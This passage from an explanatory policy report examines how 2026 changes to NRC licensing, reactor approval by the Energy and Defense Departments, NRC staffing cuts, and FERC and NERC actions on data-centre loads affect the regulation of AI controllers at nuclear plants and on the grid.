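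**Design criteria.** Applicants could justify a departure from the General Design Criteria in their application, without a separate exemption request. Those criteria include Criterion 22, on diversity in protection systems, and Criterion 24, on separating protection from control. The NRC says it would still review the justification the same way. If so, the change would save paperwork but would not make the technical argument easier. A company that wanted Case B, the AI controller for feedwater or power, to exchange data with the protection system would still have to show that the connection was safe.

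Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes another measure that would let companies propose alternatives to more of the technical standards in section 50.55a. This would change little for digital protection, because companies can already propose alternatives to the paragraph that requires IEEE 603.

The proposal would also define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the regulations, and guidance would set numerical thresholds for sorting events. The NRC already treats shared software defects as beyond the design basis. A threshold based on frequency would be hard to apply to them, because nobody has good data on how often they cause failures.

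### Reactors approved by other departments

The Defense Department, like the Energy Department, can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to create a faster path to a commercial licence for designs that either department has tested, and to focus on risks those tests did not cover.

The NRC began by releasing guidance for its own staff in January 2026. Camacho (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that the guidance lets staff observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and submit comments. Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel, welcomed the transparency and said the agency's own licensing process remained in place. Opponents of the order worried that the NRC would be unable to double-check the departments' conclusions.

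The rule that followed in October 2026 lets applicants reuse analyses, test data and other information from the departments' projects. The NRC received nearly 140 distinct comments on it, according to FedScoop. Supporters included the Heritage Foundation and two reactor developers, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, and they described traditional licensing as slow and expensive. Both developers have a direct interest, since the Energy Department chose them for its reactor pilot programme in 2025. Their basic point is still sound, because repeating a valid test costs money and provides no new information.

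The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York. Commenters objected that some of the data might be classified, which would limit public scrutiny, and that the departments may accept different levels of risk from those accepted for commercial plants. The NRC responded by adding a subsection stating that safety standards do not change, and said that no other agency would take over its review. Nieh had made the same promise in April, when he said there would be no "rubber stamping", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026).

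This route may be the quickest way for a learned controller such as Case B to gain operating experience. A developer could run it on a demonstration reactor under the Energy Department's authority and take the records to the NRC. The records would be useful evidence about normal operation but weak evidence about rare failures. If a demonstration reactor completed 100 test trips without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 3 in 100. Reviewers would also have to check whether the commercial plant ran the same software version under the same conditions.

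### Fewer people to review the evidence

The NRC is making these changes while it loses staff. FedScoop reported that more staff than normal were leaving, and the White House's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". Senators asked whether staff under pressure might skip steps in licensing.

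One argument for a smaller NRC is that if it stops reviewing edits to bibliographies, it needs fewer reviewers, and the companies that pay its fees should pay less. Saunders replies that taxpayers would save little, because licence holders already cover more than 80% of the operating budget. He concludes that the administration wants to weaken the NRC's ability to refuse. He is inferring this motive, and the administration's stated aim of building reactors faster could also explain the cuts.

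Whatever the motive, risk-informed options require software reviewers to use more judgement. A reviewer can check a fixed trip limit against a rule, but has to judge whether the hazard analysis for a learned model is complete enough. Nieh acknowledged that the July proposal's value will depend partly on staff skills. Experience is already short in cyber security, where a third of the qualified inspectors had less than a year in the job.

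The order also told the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. As of 1 September, the NRC planned to publish a rule on the "rescission" of committee functions on 30 September 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The committee argued for keeping a manual way to shut down a reactor without software, and warned that the draft guidance on risk-based changes contains little on how to judge defence in depth. A first application for Case A would surely count as novel, so the committee would probably still review it, but it may have fewer chances to comment on gradual changes in guidance, which affect many more plants.

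At the NRC's AI workshop in September 2026, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she wanted AI to help inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Search tools could help a new employee find an old decision, but they are a poor replacement for someone who remembers why the agency made it.

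### Large loads on the grid

Data centres have also prompted action on the grid, but most of it concerns how they connect and who pays. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system, and asked for final action by 30 April 2026. It is unconfirmed whether FERC met that date. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centres located beside power plants. Neither the directive nor the order covers what software may control in a grid control centre, so neither would help or hinder Case D, the AI agent that dispatches generators.

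Supporters of federal rules want faster, more predictable connections. Many states object that FERC would be regulating retail service, which the Federal Power Act leaves to them. Consumer advocates worry that households will pay for lines built for data centres. These disputes are serious, but they concern money and jurisdiction rather than what software may control.

NERC's concern is closer to software. On 10 July 2024 a faulty transmission line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected automatically. According to NERC's review, equipment at the data centres counted the dips and switched to backup power, and staff then had to reconnect some of the load by hand. Grid operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once. The grid survived, but similar control settings at separate sites had produced one large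 disturbance, as large as the whole fleet of home inverters in Case E.

In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending that grid companies study how large loads behave and set clearer technical requirements for them. Companies had to respond but did not have to adopt the recommendations. Requirements on how a data centre rides through a disturbance would limit its control settings, much as the standards for inverters do, but would not limit an AI that decides when to run the computers. An operator that shifted 1,000 megawatts of computing from one hour to another would move about as much power as a large reactor produces, without using anything that CIP-002 rates.

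### Who wants tighter rules

Pressure for stricter rules is strongest in grid security, where some changes are already binding. Owners of smaller inverter-based plants have had to comply with some NERC standards since May 2026, and FERC has approved stronger protection for low-impact systems. NERC's CIP Roadmap would go further on remote access but proposes only to monitor aggregators. The attack in Poland strengthens the case for wider coverage, while the cost to small owners and the limits of federal jurisdiction weaken it.

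The NRC's proposal to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which includes a clause on common-cause failure, would tighten the nuclear rules slightly.

Saunders wants something much broader. He argues that the NRC was wrong to regulate AI like any other software in a plant, because AI learns, changes and fails differently. He regards the agency's recent research on AI cyber security and validation as an implicit admission of this. His description fits a model that keeps learning in service better than a frozen one. The present rules already make Case A very hard to license, because it would need traceable requirements and, in practice, a diverse backup. They lack a standard of evidence for learned models. The NRC could supply one in guidance, without a new regulation, and guidance would be easier to revise than a regulation as testing methods improve.

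At the September workshop, Carusone similarly said the NRC needs to understand what an AI system does, what evidence supports it and "how it could fail". She said the agency is examining where its regulatory approach may have to change. The NRC planned to publish a new AI strategy within months, with goals for 2027, but had not proposed a rule specific to AI in safety systems.
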